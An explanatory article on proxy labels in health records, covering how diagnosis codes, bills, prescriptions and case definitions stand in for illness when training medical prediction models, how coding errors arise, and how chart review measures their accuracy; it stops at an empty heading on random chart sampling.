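# Proxy labels in health records: how medical models are trained on them and how chart review checks them

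## What a proxy label is and why medical models are trained on them

A proxy label is a piece of recorded data, such as a diagnosis code on a hospital bill, that stands in for an illness when researchers train a model to predict that illness. Most prediction models built from health records are trained on proxy labels because nobody has examined every patient in the database to determine who had the disease. The database contains what clinicians wrote down, ordered, prescribed and billed for, and researchers convert some of this into a yes-or-no label for each patient.

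### Records and claims

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. By 2021, 96% of acute care hospitals in the United States outside the federal system used one, according to *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*. Part of the record is structured, meaning that it is stored in fixed fields a computer can count. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a model trained only on structured data: age, sex and race, the type of each visit, the complaint that brought the patient in, diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and billed procedures. Its training data contained 115 billion such events from 118 million patients, taken from a database that the record-software company Epic pools across 310 health systems. The rest of a record is free text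 and images, such as doctors' notes and scans, which contain much of the clinical detail.

Claims data are the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers, with codes for the diagnosis and for the procedure or drug. *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on evidence from claims and electronic health records (EHRs), lists what each source tends to lack. A claims database covers patients only while they stay with the insurer, and a drug that someone buys out of pocket leaves no claim. An EHR covers the care that one health system or network provides, so a stay at a hospital outside it may not appear. Both sources gain an entry only when a patient uses the health system, so if a person with dangerously high blood sugar and a healthy person both never see a doctor, their records are equally blank.

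### The true condition and the recorded label

A supervised medical model learns from examples that pair each patient's inputs (age, past diagnoses, test results) with a label, usually 1 for ill and 0 for not ill. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. If the label is "has a diabetes code by the end of the year", the model learns to estimate the chance of a diabetes code, not the chance of diabetes itself. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) gave an early warning that neither outcomes nor inputs are measured perfectly in health data, and that an algorithm can reproduce or even magnify the errors in human judgement that the data contain.

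The size of the gap depends heavily on the illness. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured it for three conditions by comparing blood tests with medical records for 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a British study that tested participants' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw any need. Of those whose blood sugar was in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for diabetes on record. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Within five years, 81% of the people in the diabetes range who had lacked a record had gained a diagnosis or prescription, compared with 31% of those in the anaemia range.

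Not all of this is error, because one abnormal result is not a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably decide to leave a borderline value alone. Jeong and colleagues therefore distinguish between the abnormal measurement, the clinician's awareness of the condition, and the entry in the record. Their anaemia figures partly support the point about borderline values. Among people with no entry at first, 23% of those just under the haemoglobin threshold had one five years later, compared with 54% of those furthest below it. But nearly half of the most anaemic group still had no entry.

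Errors in a proxy label would do less harm if they were random. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) note in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that studies in several fields suggest they are not, although researchers often assume they are. Their paper gives the example of an arrest record, which is a proxy for committing a crime but does not differ from it by chance alone. Error that varies systematically with patients' characteristics is label bias.

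### The main kinds of proxy

Model builders have several recorded quantities to choose from.

- A diagnosis code, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. Waxler and colleagues, for instance, treat a patient as having developed chronic heart failure when one of the ICD codes for it appears.
- A bill or a cost. Slides from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe an algorithm, deployed for more than 100 million people, that picked patients for extra care by predicting their health costs.
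- The result of a test that a clinician ordered. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, labelled hospital admissions for high potassium and six other conditions by the laboratory value.
- A prescription or other treatment. Jeong and colleagues count a glucose-lowering drug as a record of diabetes, and iron as a record of anaemia.
- A later diagnosis. *TEDDY* (2026) presents a model that takes a child's history of hospital diagnoses and predicts the ones to come, so that its label is a code which had not yet appeared when the prediction was made.

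A count, such as the number of times doctors' notes mention the disease, can also serve as a proxy label. *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026) calls such quantities "silver-standard labels" because they come from the record without an expert reading it.

A rule then turns each patient's entries into a single label. Researchers call this rule a case definition, or a computable phenotype. Experts can write it by hand, or a separate model can learn it, according to the review *When algorithms infer gender*. A common handwritten rule requires one ICD code from a hospital stay or two from outpatient visits within two years. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, found that the definitions published by Medicare, the US public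 insurer for older people, use this rule for 24 of 30 conditions. The choice of rule can greatly change how many patients are counted as having a condition. In their data from the University of California, Los Angeles, 39,470 patients had at least one code for colon polyps, and 13,995 had at least two.

Whether any of these quantities is a proxy depends on the question. Comet also predicts how long patients will stay in hospital and whether they will return within 30 days, and for those tasks the record holds something close to the outcome itself. Similarly, an insurer can train a model on spending to forecast next year's spending, but spending becomes a proxy when someone uses the forecast to judge who is sick.

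### Why model builders use them

The usual check on a proxy label is chart review, in which trained readers go through a patient's full record and follow a written protocol to decide whether the condition was present. Their decision serves as the reference standard, the best available judgement, although it can be wrong.

Chart review could in principle supply the training labels too, but it seldom does because it takes too long. Staff who screened patients for clinical trials needed about 20 minutes per chart, according to *Translating evidence into practice*. Physicians working through complex cases in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* averaged 24 minutes. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 charts would take one reader about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Comet's 118 million patients would take about 39 million hours.

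Careful reviews can be far slower than that. *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* reports that four skilled reviewers spent six months checking a short list of variables for 100 patients, and did not review the other 900 in the study. Kang and colleagues had 780,873 adults in their database and read 920 charts to check the codes for 23 conditions. The 2018 review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* found that most expert-checked samples in two large US collections held only 100 to 300 patients, and that much of the research skipped expert review altogether. Language models are reducing the time people need to spend on review. The automated screening in *Translating evidence into practice* took about four hours of human set-up, regardless of the number of patients. The harder question is now how accurately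 the models read the charts.

Codes, by contrast, are already in the record. *The Role of Electronic Health Records in Advancing Genomic Medicine* traces their use in research to Medicare billing, which required diagnosis and procedure codes in machine-readable form. Researchers found that they could use these codes to track why older people were admitted to hospital. A code-based label also covers the whole database without extra work, because the rule counts anyone without the code as a "no". But a "no" may mean either that a doctor ruled the illness out or that nobody checked for it.

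The last attraction of ICD codes is that they are standard, so one case definition can run unchanged in hundreds of hospitals, but hospitals use the codes differently. Guo and colleagues compared two children's hospitals, one in Toronto and one at Stanford, on seven conditions that a blood test can establish. Stanford's admissions were more likely to carry the diagnosis code for each condition, with odds ranging from 2.2 times as high for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) to 18.4 times as high for high potassium. The test results differed much less, so most of the gap came from coding. The labels used to train a model at one hospital could therefore differ considerably from those at the other, even for similar patients.

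### Measuring how wrong a label is

An invented cohort of 10,000 patients illustrates the standard measures. In this cohort, 1,000 patients have an illness. A diagnosis code marks 600 of them, along with 90 patients who are well.

| | Truly ill | Truly well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| Code absent | 400 | 8,910 | 9,310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who have the code, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Specificity is the share of well patients who do not have it, 8,910 of 9,000, or 99%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients with the code who are ill, 600 of 690, or 87.0%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of patients without the code who are well, 8,910 of 9,310, or 95.7%. Despite the high NPV, 400 patients without the code are ill, which is 40% of all ill patients. Counting codes would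 give a prevalence of 6.9%, when the true prevalence is 10%.

PPV and NPV also depend on how common the illness is. With *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Keep the code exactly as good as before, with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and let the illness become rarer:

| Ill patients per 10,000 | Ill and marked | Well but marked | PPV | NPV |
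|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| 500 | 300 | 95 | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 37.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5.7% | over 99.9% |

As a disease becomes rarer, the number of true cases falls, but the number of well patients, who produce the false positives, hardly changes. When one patient in a hundred is ill, most people with the code do not have the disease. This is why the FDA warns against applying a positive predictive value (PPV) from one database or population to another, and why a code that works well in a specialist clinic can work badly across a whole region.

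Real tables of this kind are too rare. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) report in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* that several teams had built models to predict gestational diabetes (diabetes that begins in pregnancy) from health records, and that none had described checking the label. They checked it at a Dublin maternity hospital against the diabetes team's list of laboratory-confirmed cases. Among 37,651 pregnancies, the record and the list agreed on 3,388 cases. The record missed 564 cases on the list and added 771 that were not on it, and neither showed the condition in the other 32,928 pregnancies. The label therefore had a sensitivity of 85.7%, a specificity of 97.7%, a PPV of 81.5% and an NPV of 98.3%. Its sensitivity is almost 26 points higher than the invented code's, at nearly the same prevalence, but its PPV is lower because its specificity is 1.3 points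 lower and well patients far outnumber ill ones. The PPV fell to 70% in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted the hospital's screening, and was 89% the year after.

Two further measures suit prediction models, which give each patient a score instead of a yes or no. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented code can act as a crude score, 1 if present and 0 if absent. If one ill and one well patient are chosen at random, the chance that only the ill one has the code is 0.60 × 0.99, or 0.594. The chance that they tie, both with the code or both without, is 0.402. Half of that is 0.201, so the AUROC is 0.594 + 0.201, or 0.795. For comparison, the logistic regression model that Germaine and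 colleagues trained on data from early pregnancy reached 0.817.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. A model that gave every marked patient in the invented cohort a risk of 87.0%, and every unmarked patient 4.3%, would be perfectly calibrated. Halving all its predictions would make the risks far too low but leave the AUROC at 0.795, because the patients would stay in the same order.

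Both measures compare the scores with a label, which is often the same proxy. In *TEDDY*, the reported figures measure how well the model anticipates a child's first recorded diagnosis. A model of the invented cohort that matched the code in the same way would predict an average risk of 6.9%. It would look perfectly calibrated against the code but would understate the risk of illness by nearly a third.

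## How an illness becomes a code, and where errors enter

Before a diagnosis code reaches a database, the patient has to seek care, a clinician has to order a test, recognise the illness and write it down, and the clinician or a coder has to pick a code for it. A case definition then turns the codes into a label. Each step misses some ill patients, and some well patients get the code by mistake.

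In the invented cohort of 10,000 patients, the code misses 400 of the 1,000 ill patients and marks 90 well ones. Those errors could build up as follows (the split between the steps is invented too):

| Step | Ill patients lost | Ill patients remaining | Well patients who gain the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient seeks care | 80 | 920 | 0 |
| Clinician orders the right test | 120 | 800 | 40 |
| Clinician recognises the illness | 80 | 720 | 25 |
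| Clinician writes it up | 60 | 660 | 15 |
| Coder assigns the code | 60 | 600 | 10 |

No step loses more than about 13% of the ill patients who reach it, yet 40% of them end up without the code.

### Seeking care, testing and recognition

Many patients are missing from a database because it doesn't cover the clinics that treat them. Sweden's National Patient Register covers hospital stays and specialist outpatient visits but not primary care, where most people with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or depression are treated. Everhov, Frisell and colleagues (2025) found 89 studies that checked the register's codes, none of them for those three conditions, in *Diagnostic accuracy in the Swedish national patient register*. Some illnesses are rarely brought to a doctor at all. At the University of California, Los Angeles, 0.68% of women had a code for premenstrual syndrome or its severe form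 over seven years, while pooled estimates of its prevalence are about 50%. Mild symptoms probably explain part of that gap. Kang and colleagues also point to younger women's fewer visits and the low priority that medicine has given to women's health.

Many patients who seek care never have the test that would identify the cause of their illness. In routine care, fewer than 10% of children with a flu-like illness or an upper respiratory infection have a laboratory test, and more than half receive only a general code that names no virus (Waxse, Bustos Carrillo and colleagues, 2025, *Computable phenotypes to identify respiratory viral infections in the All of Us*). Testing also varies with age, season, severity and how rural the area is, so a difference in codes between two groups may reflect only a difference in testing.

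A positive test does not guarantee a code either. Seven public hospitals in New South Wales tested 16,439 inpatients for influenza in 2016 and 2017, and 2,759 were positive. Of these, 378 had no influenza code, according to *Evaluation of the accuracy of diagnostic coding for influenza*. The code's sensitivity was therefore 86.3% (the abstract gives 93.1%, which does not match its own counts). Coding was more accurate when the result came back before the patient went home, presumably because late results can be left out of the discharge summary. For rhinovirus, the usual cause of colds, Waxse and colleagues found that a code picked up only 9.2% of laboratory-confirmed episodes.

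Blood tests make this loss easy to measure, because an abnormal result stays in the record even if no one codes it. In the comparison of children's hospitals in Toronto and Stanford and Stanford's adult hospital, codes for seven abnormalities had an average sensitivity of 20.3% and an average specificity of 98.4% against the test results. The coding gap between the two children's hospitals was far wider for high potassium than for low neutrophils, so a correction calculated for one abnormality would not work for another.

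Toronto's doctors ordered fewer tests per day in hospital, but most of the gap came from differences in coding. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results also had more codes, with rank correlations from 0.51 for low sodium to 0.87 for low neutrophils. In Toronto, the correlations ranged from 0.01 for low blood sugar to 0.36 for anaemia. A model trained on Toronto's codes for low blood sugar could learn which wards tend to enter the code and almost nothing about which wards have more children with the condition. Laboratory labels can also be inconsistent, because the two hospitals used different normal ranges for potassium and platelets. The same platelet count could be normal in one and abnormal in the other.

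### From the note to the code

After a hospital stay in the United States, a certified coder reads the record and assigns a principal diagnosis and any secondary ones. Software then converts the codes into a diagnosis-related group, which largely determines what Medicare pays. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes up to three levels within a group, with serious additional diagnoses justifying a higher level. Missing a secondary diagnosis can therefore reduce the hospital's payment, and exaggerating one can increase it.

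Coders depend on what clinicians have written. In a 2026 survey of 162 Portuguese coders, *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, 67% reported copied and pasted text as a common problem, and 52% reported acronyms that nobody had spelled out. Copying can keep a diagnosis in the notes after doctors have abandoned it. Missing notes can leave a real illness uncoded. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which doctors properly documented kidney injury in only 43% of patients whose blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had doubled.

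The coding rules themselves add and remove cases. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a hospital coder who finds "probable", "suspected" or "still to be ruled out" beside a diagnosis at discharge must code the condition as if the patient had it. FPM's *Three things to remember when choosing a code without a diagnosis* (2019) explains that outpatient clinics follow the opposite rule: they may not code a suspected condition, only the symptoms, signs or test results. "Probable pneumonia" is therefore coded as pneumonia at hospital discharge, but as a symptom such as a cough in a clinic. A dataset that pools the two settings contains false positives from hospitals and false negatives from clinics, and a model can easily learn this as a difference between the patients.

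Hospital coders may report an additional diagnosis only if it affected the stay, for instance by needing treatment, tests or extra nursing. An old illness that played no part in the admission should not be coded. This is sensible for billing, but the codes from one admission are therefore a poor record of everything the patient has.

In practice, outpatient data also include suspected conditions. UCLA's record software, Epic, requires a diagnosis with each order, and ICD has no code to show that a clinician is only checking for a condition. Kang and colleagues found that clinicians had entered osteoporosis and aortic aneurysm codes when ordering scans to check for those conditions. Bone thinning that falls short of osteoporosis has no specific code, so some patients with it also received the osteoporosis code. Some patients taking prescribed amphetamines for attention deficit hyperactivity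 disorder (ADHD) had a substance use code because of a positive drug screen.

Even an accurate code has errors of this kind. In *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, the diabetes code had a PPV of 94.2%. Of the 38 admissions counted as wrongly coded, 12 involved patients whose blood sugar had risen because of steroid treatment or acute illness, nine involved patients with prediabetes, and four involved patients with a different type of diabetes. In seven, the patient was taking glucose-lowering drugs but the record held no laboratory values to confirm the diagnosis, so some of those codes may have been right.

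Clinicians who choose codes themselves during a shift are less accurate. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* reports that raters judged 66.8% of clinicians' codes from four Tasmanian emergency departments accurate and 4.3% incorrect, with the rest in between. The raters agreed only moderately on which codes were accurate.

### Case definitions

A case definition begins with a list of codes, and two experts can draw up different lists for the same illness. The US veterans' database used in *Phecoder* (Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues, 2026) contains 67,632 ICD codes. *Phecoder* cites a comparison of three hand-made lists for suicide attempts, applied to the same patients, whose sensitivity ranged from 30.7% to 56.3% against a standard survey. The paper's program ranks codes by how closely their descriptions match a phrase such as "eating disorders", and a clinician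 then marks the relevant ones. Across six psychiatric conditions, the longer lists raised the number of potential cases by a median of 200%, and by 700% for bipolar disorder. Nobody read those patients' charts, so it is unclear how many of the new cases have the illness and how many merely have a related code.

The next choice is how many codes to require. Suppose 400 of the 600 ill patients with a code in the invented cohort have a second code on another day, as do 20 of the 90 well patients with a code. Requiring two codes then raises the PPV from 87.0% to 95.2% but lowers sensitivity from 60% to 40%.

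Kang and colleagues measured the same trade-off for 23 conditions. Requiring a second code raised the average PPV from 90% to 94% and dropped an average of 38% of patients, but the benefit varied by condition. For substance use disorders, 36,328 patients had at least one code, with a PPV of 75%, and 17,389 had at least two, with a PPV of 100%. If those PPVs are accurate, the stricter rule removes about 9,100 false cases and 9,900 true ones. For colon polyps the PPV was 100% either way, so all 25,475 patients whom the stricter rule dropped were apparently true cases. A doctor may code a polyp only once, when removing it, whereas patients with blood cancers averaged almost 31 codes each. A two-code rule therefore favours illnesses that need continuing care, and probably the sicker patients within each illness.

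These PPVs are based on 20 charts per rule and condition, so even a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true PPV as low as 83%. The drop in PPV for aortic aneurysm from 79% to 68% with a second code is probably noise.

Adding drugs to the rule can do better than counting codes. Waxse and colleagues used *All of Us*, a US research programme that collects volunteers' health records. They grouped related entries within 90 days into one episode and compared various rules for influenza with laboratory results:

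| Rule | True cases found | False positives | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code or an antiviral prescription | 1,496 | 778 | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| One code | 1,315 | 572 | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Two codes | 691 | 194 | 35.1% | 78.1% |
| Two codes, or one code and an antiviral | 939 | 238 | 47.7% | 79.8% |
| Three codes | 360 | 68 | 18.3% | 84.1% |
| Three codes, or one or two codes and an antiviral | 760 | 133 | 38.6% | 85.1% |

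(Each number of codes is a minimum, except in "one or two codes".) Requiring two codes and then three, instead of one, raises the PPV but misses more cases, as at UCLA. But accepting an antiviral prescription in place of a missing code improves both measures, so the fourth rule does better than the third and the sixth better than the fifth. A prescription is useful only as support for a code. Alone it had a PPV of 46.8%, since doctors often prescribe on suspicion. For Covid-19, prescriptions made little difference because fewer than 5% of episodes included an antiviral. All these figures come from patients with a test result, of whom 5.7% were positive, and the PPV among untested patients could be quite different.

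Laboratory values can be used in a definition in the same way, and for conditions such as high potassium they can replace the code. But a patient without a test still counts as a "no", whether or not they have the condition.

A model can also learn the definition. In *Learning statistical models of phenotypes using noisy labeled training data*, Agarwal, Podchiyska and colleagues (2016) searched notes at Stanford for terms specific to type 2 diabetes, ignoring negated mentions and family history. They labelled 750 patients with such a term as cases and 750 without one as controls, then trained a logistic regression on the rest of the record, excluding the search terms. Its strongest features included the drug metformin and high glucose readings. Against charts that clinicians had reviewed, the keyword labels had a PPV of 81% and the model had a PPV of 90%. A model can be more accurate than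 the labels it was trained on when the errors are scattered, because no consistent pattern in the record goes with them. An existing handwritten rule had a higher PPV for diabetes, at 96%, but for heart attacks the model did slightly better than the rule, at 86% against 84%.

These PPVs overstate how well all the methods would perform where the illness is less common, because half the patients in the reviewed set were ill. A PPV of 90% in that set means nine true cases for every false one. In the invented cohort, well patients outnumber ill ones nine to one, so the same error rates would produce one false case for every true one, a PPV of 50%. The handwritten rule's PPV would fall to about 73%.

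*Use of Noisy Labels as Weak Learners to Identify Incompletely Ascertainable Outcomes* describes a method for identifying breathing problems caused by opioids. Experts write several rough rules that draw on different kinds of data, and one model combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each record. A second model then trains on those probabilities. The method suits conditions that no single code or test captures, but its labels still depend on what clinicians recorded.

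### How accurate codes are overall

*Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that checked codes against a reference standard, most often medical charts. The middle half of the sensitivity estimates ranged from 44.0% to 91.4%, and of the PPV estimates from 59.4% to 91.1%. Specificity varied much less, from 90.0% to 99.6%, but at 90%, 900 well patients in the invented cohort would still receive the code.

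Sensitivity varied widely within some chapters of the ICD and less within others:

| Type of condition | Studies | Middle half of sensitivity estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hormonal, nutritional and metabolic | 7 | 18.4% to 93.6% |
| Infectious and parasitic | 18 | 29.0% to 82.5% |
| Digestive | 13 | 37.0% to 96.0% |
| Cancers | 21 | 70.4% to 99.9% |
| Eye | 3 | 88.5% to 100% |

Campbell and colleagues offer several explanations for the spread: patients differ in how readily they seek care, coders differ in training, and hospitals have switched between versions of the ICD. An earlier review of heart attack codes found sensitivities from 36% to 94%, depending partly on whether researchers counted only the main diagnosis and whether they required a definite heart attack or accepted a possible one. The 2026 review did not test how much each factor contributes. It rated 125 of the 280 studies as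 at high risk of bias in their reference standard, so some of the spread must come from the checking rather than the codes. All but two of the studies came from high-income countries.

The share of cases that a code captures varies even for one disease with a clear laboratory test. The influenza code captured 86.3% of confirmed cases in New South Wales and 66.8% in *All of Us*. *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data* reports 38.8% at a Berlin children's hospital.

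The range is somewhat narrower within a single national system. In the Swedish studies that Everhov and colleagues reviewed, the median PPV against patient charts was 84%, with the middle half between 72% and 93%, and the median sensitivity against other registers and cohorts was 73%. Codes for operations had a median PPV of 97%, as one might expect, since an operation either happened or did not. Among illnesses, broad categories did better than exact ones. The code group for inflammatory bowel disease had a PPV of 93%, but the code for Crohn's disease, one of its two main forms, had a PPV of 72%. The PPV was 96% for any dementia and 64% for Alzheimer's disease. The strictness of the reference standard could matter as much as the code. Heart failure codes had a PPV of 62% if the chart had to show a definite case and 94% if a probable one was enough. Poor results may go unpublished, as Everhov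 and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers usually check codes they hope to use.

Their review also explains why a case definition that works well in one country may not work as well in another. To identify inflammatory bowel disease, Danish researchers needed one listing of the diagnosis and Swedish researchers needed two. A Canadian definition required five contacts or hospital stays. The Canadian data included primary care, where doctors could claim extra payment for seeing patients with a chronic disease, so a single code was weaker evidence of illness.

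### When coding changes and the disease does not

Payment rules and coding habits also change within one hospital. Rhee and colleagues compared codes for organ failure with fixed clinical criteria, such as days on a ventilator, at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They studied 191,695 admissions in which a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign that the doctor suspected infection. The rate of such admissions with at least one failing organ rose 54% when counted by codes, from 575 to 885 per 10,000 hospital admissions. It rose 6% when counted by the clinical criteria, from 896 to 952.

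Acute kidney failure changed the most. Its code became more common while the condition, as measured clinically, became less common. The code's sensitivity rose from 59.3% to 87.5%, but its PPV fell from 65.2% to 41.5% because coders were assigning it to milder cases. The average rise in creatinine among coded cases fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per decilitre.

One likely cause is money, because in 2007 Medicare tied hospital payments more closely to severity of illness. Sensitivity rose for every code in the study except the one for a low platelet count, which was not on Medicare's list of major complications. Medical definitions were also changing. A 2007 standard counted a creatinine rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre as kidney injury, while the study's criterion required a level of at least 2.0 and a 50% rise from the patient's baseline. Many codes that the study counts as false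 positives were therefore correct by the newer standard, and its data cannot separate the two causes.

Either way, the label's meaning changed. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the death rate hardly moved, from 14.1% to 13.8%, but among patients with an organ failure code it fell from 17.9% to 14.7%, which could be mistaken for better care. A model trained on the 2005 codes would have learned to predict a more severe illness than the same code marked in 2013.

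Other hospitals were coding more too. *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding* (Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, 2015) found that the average number of diagnosis codes per admission at a large St. Louis hospital grew by 16.6% a year between 2008 and 2012, while the share of patients with a heavy burden of chronic illness stayed the same. Software that searches charts for diagnoses the coders left out could raise the number of codes again without any change in the patients.

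A sudden event can change how clinicians use a code within weeks. Early in 2020, entries for the ordinary coronaviruses that cause colds jumped above every earlier peak in *All of Us*, but without any positive tests. Clinicians were probably recording Covid-19 under the nearest available code. Waxse and colleagues had to discard every code for these viruses recorded after February 1, 2020.

Researchers can catch such shifts only by checking codes repeatedly. But Campbell and colleagues found that the number of new validation studies has declined since 2021, and that the existing ones draw most heavily on patient data from 2005 to 2013.

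## How chart review measures the error in a label

Before anyone opens a chart, researchers decide what counts as a case and which patients' charts to review. These two choices largely determine what the review can measure.

### Defining a case

The clinical definition has to be detailed enough for two readers to apply it the same way. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA calls this the conceptual definition and separates it from the operational definition, the rule that picks cases out of the database. "Case definition" in the guidance means the clinical criteria, not the rule. One of the FDA's examples is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its clinical criteria are sudden onset, rapid progression, at least one major skin criterion, and at least one major criterion involving circulation or breathing.

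The readers in *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* used the American Diabetes Association's criteria. A patient qualified with glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) of at least 6.5%, or with a glucose level above set thresholds when fasting, after a standard sugar drink, or at any time of day if the patient also had symptoms. One abnormal result was not enough unless the patient's blood sugar was unmistakably high. Neither a doctor's note of diabetes nor a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug was enough on its own. Readers could search the electronic record from its start to the day of discharge.

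Such choices change the measured PPV. Seven coded patients took glucose-lowering drugs but had no confirming tests, and counting them as diabetic would have raised the PPV in the sample from 95.2% to 96.1%.

For some illnesses, many charts lack the decisive test. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *An independently validated, portable algorithm for the rapid identification of COPD patients*, studied chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which doctors confirm with a breathing test. Of the 182 charts they used to train their algorithm, 53 had no breathing test result. For those patients, the chart readers accepted any three of five other signs: a history of smoking, two or more notes confirming the diagnosis, emphysema on a scan, COPD drugs, or a lung specialist's diagnosis. This is reasonable, but most of these signs reflect what earlier doctors believed, and the codes come from the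 same doctors, so the reference standard and the label can share a mistake.

Chart reviewers often discover a gap in the definition only when they start work. Maki, Kitaoka and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and birth records*, checked insurance claims for children at the University of Tokyo Hospital. Their two paediatricians disagreed about many blood cancer codes because they had not settled whether a child in remission, admitted for some other reason, still had the disease. They agreed to count such children, and the PPV was 96%. Not counting them would have given a lower PPV from the same charts.

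### Reading the charts

An abstraction form breaks the definition into entries, such as the date and value of each test, with the verdict at the end. A second reader can check an entry like "fasting glucose 131, 4 March" against the record, which is much harder to do with only a "yes". The FDA recommends standard forms, written procedures and training for readers, particularly in studies across several hospitals, where privacy rules or separate record systems usually prevent one team from reading every chart. It also notes that a single reader's standards can drift over time.

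Blinding readers to the label keeps it from influencing their verdicts. A reader who knows that the hospital coded a patient as diabetic may accept thinner evidence or search longer for it. The Madrid readers knew neither whether an admission had the code nor which of the study's two samples it came from. The FDA is more concerned with drug studies, in which a reader who knows that a patient took the drug may be quicker to see a side effect. It suggests hiding the study question or blacking out mentions of the drug. A team that reviews only coded patients can hardly hide the code from its readers, because every chart has it.

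Two people should read each chart independently. A third reader settled the differences in Madrid, and the two paediatricians in Tokyo discussed theirs. The two lung specialists in Chu and colleagues' study overlapped on only 25 charts, to check that they agreed. Double reading takes a lot of time. The 3,136 readings for Madrid's 1,568 admissions would take more than 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

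Some charts selected for review cannot be obtained. The Madrid team selected 1,600 admissions but dropped 32 because the patients lacked the regional identifier needed to open the health record. Most patients without one come from other regions, are uninsured foreigners or are paying privately, so the study's results do not describe those groups. The FDA asks companies to estimate in advance what share of records they will obtain and to discuss how the missing ones could affect the results.

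### Reviewing only coded patients

The design that takes the least work is to read only the charts of patients who have the code. Suppose readers review 200 of the 690 coded patients in the invented cohort and confirm the illness in 174. The PPV is 87%, with a 95% interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) from 82% to 91%. This review can't be used to estimate how many ill patients the code missed, which is 400 in this cohort, because it includes only patients who have the code.

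Many studies stop there, according to *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight*, a 2021 study of Australian general practice records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* covers 19 French validation studies, of which 17 reported a PPV, 14 a sensitivity, 12 a specificity and 9 an NPV.

Maki and colleagues reported only positive predictive value (PPV) for diagnoses. Their data covered 2,554 patients under 16 admitted between 2018 and 2022. They planned to review up to 100 patients with each of six codes, enough to estimate a PPV to within about 10 percentage points, but no code had 100 patients.

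| Diagnosis code | Children with the code | Confirmed in chart | PPV | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) | 53 | 53 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Blood cancer | 80 | 77 | 96% | 90% to 99% |
| Cardiac arrest | 15 | 13 | 87% | 62% to 96% |
| Hypoplastic left heart syndrome | 22 | 19 | 86% | 67% to 95% |
| Acute myocarditis | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| Bleeding in the skull without injury | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |

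To estimate sensitivity, the researchers would have had to find the children whom the codes missed. If the myocarditis code had missed two children, those two would be among the other 2,544 patients, whose charts would take one reader about 850 hours to review. They judged this infeasible for such rare diseases.

Their data on breathing support show that a code with a perfect PPV can still miss many cases. Treatments are common in intensive care, so the researchers could pick 100 newborns at random and compare every claim with the chart, day by day. The claims listed high-flow nasal oxygen on 18 days, and the charts confirmed all 18, a PPV of 100%. But the charts showed the treatment on 36 days, so the claims had missed half of them, which a review of only the claimed days would not have found. The researchers suggest that billing rules are responsible, because a Japanese hospital can claim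 for only one kind of breathing support per day and tends to choose the one that pays more.

Reading more coded charts doesn't show how many cases the code misses, and it soon adds little precision to the estimate of positive predictive value (PPV). A table in *A strategy for validation of variables derived from large-scale electronic health record data* gives the lower confidence limit to expect for different sample sizes. If readers confirm 95% of the charts, the lower limit is 90.7% with 100 charts and 92.3% with 250. If they confirm 85%, the limits are 78.0% and 80.6%. The extra 150 charts raise the lower limit by less than three points and would be more useful if they came from patients without the code.

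### Drawing charts at random

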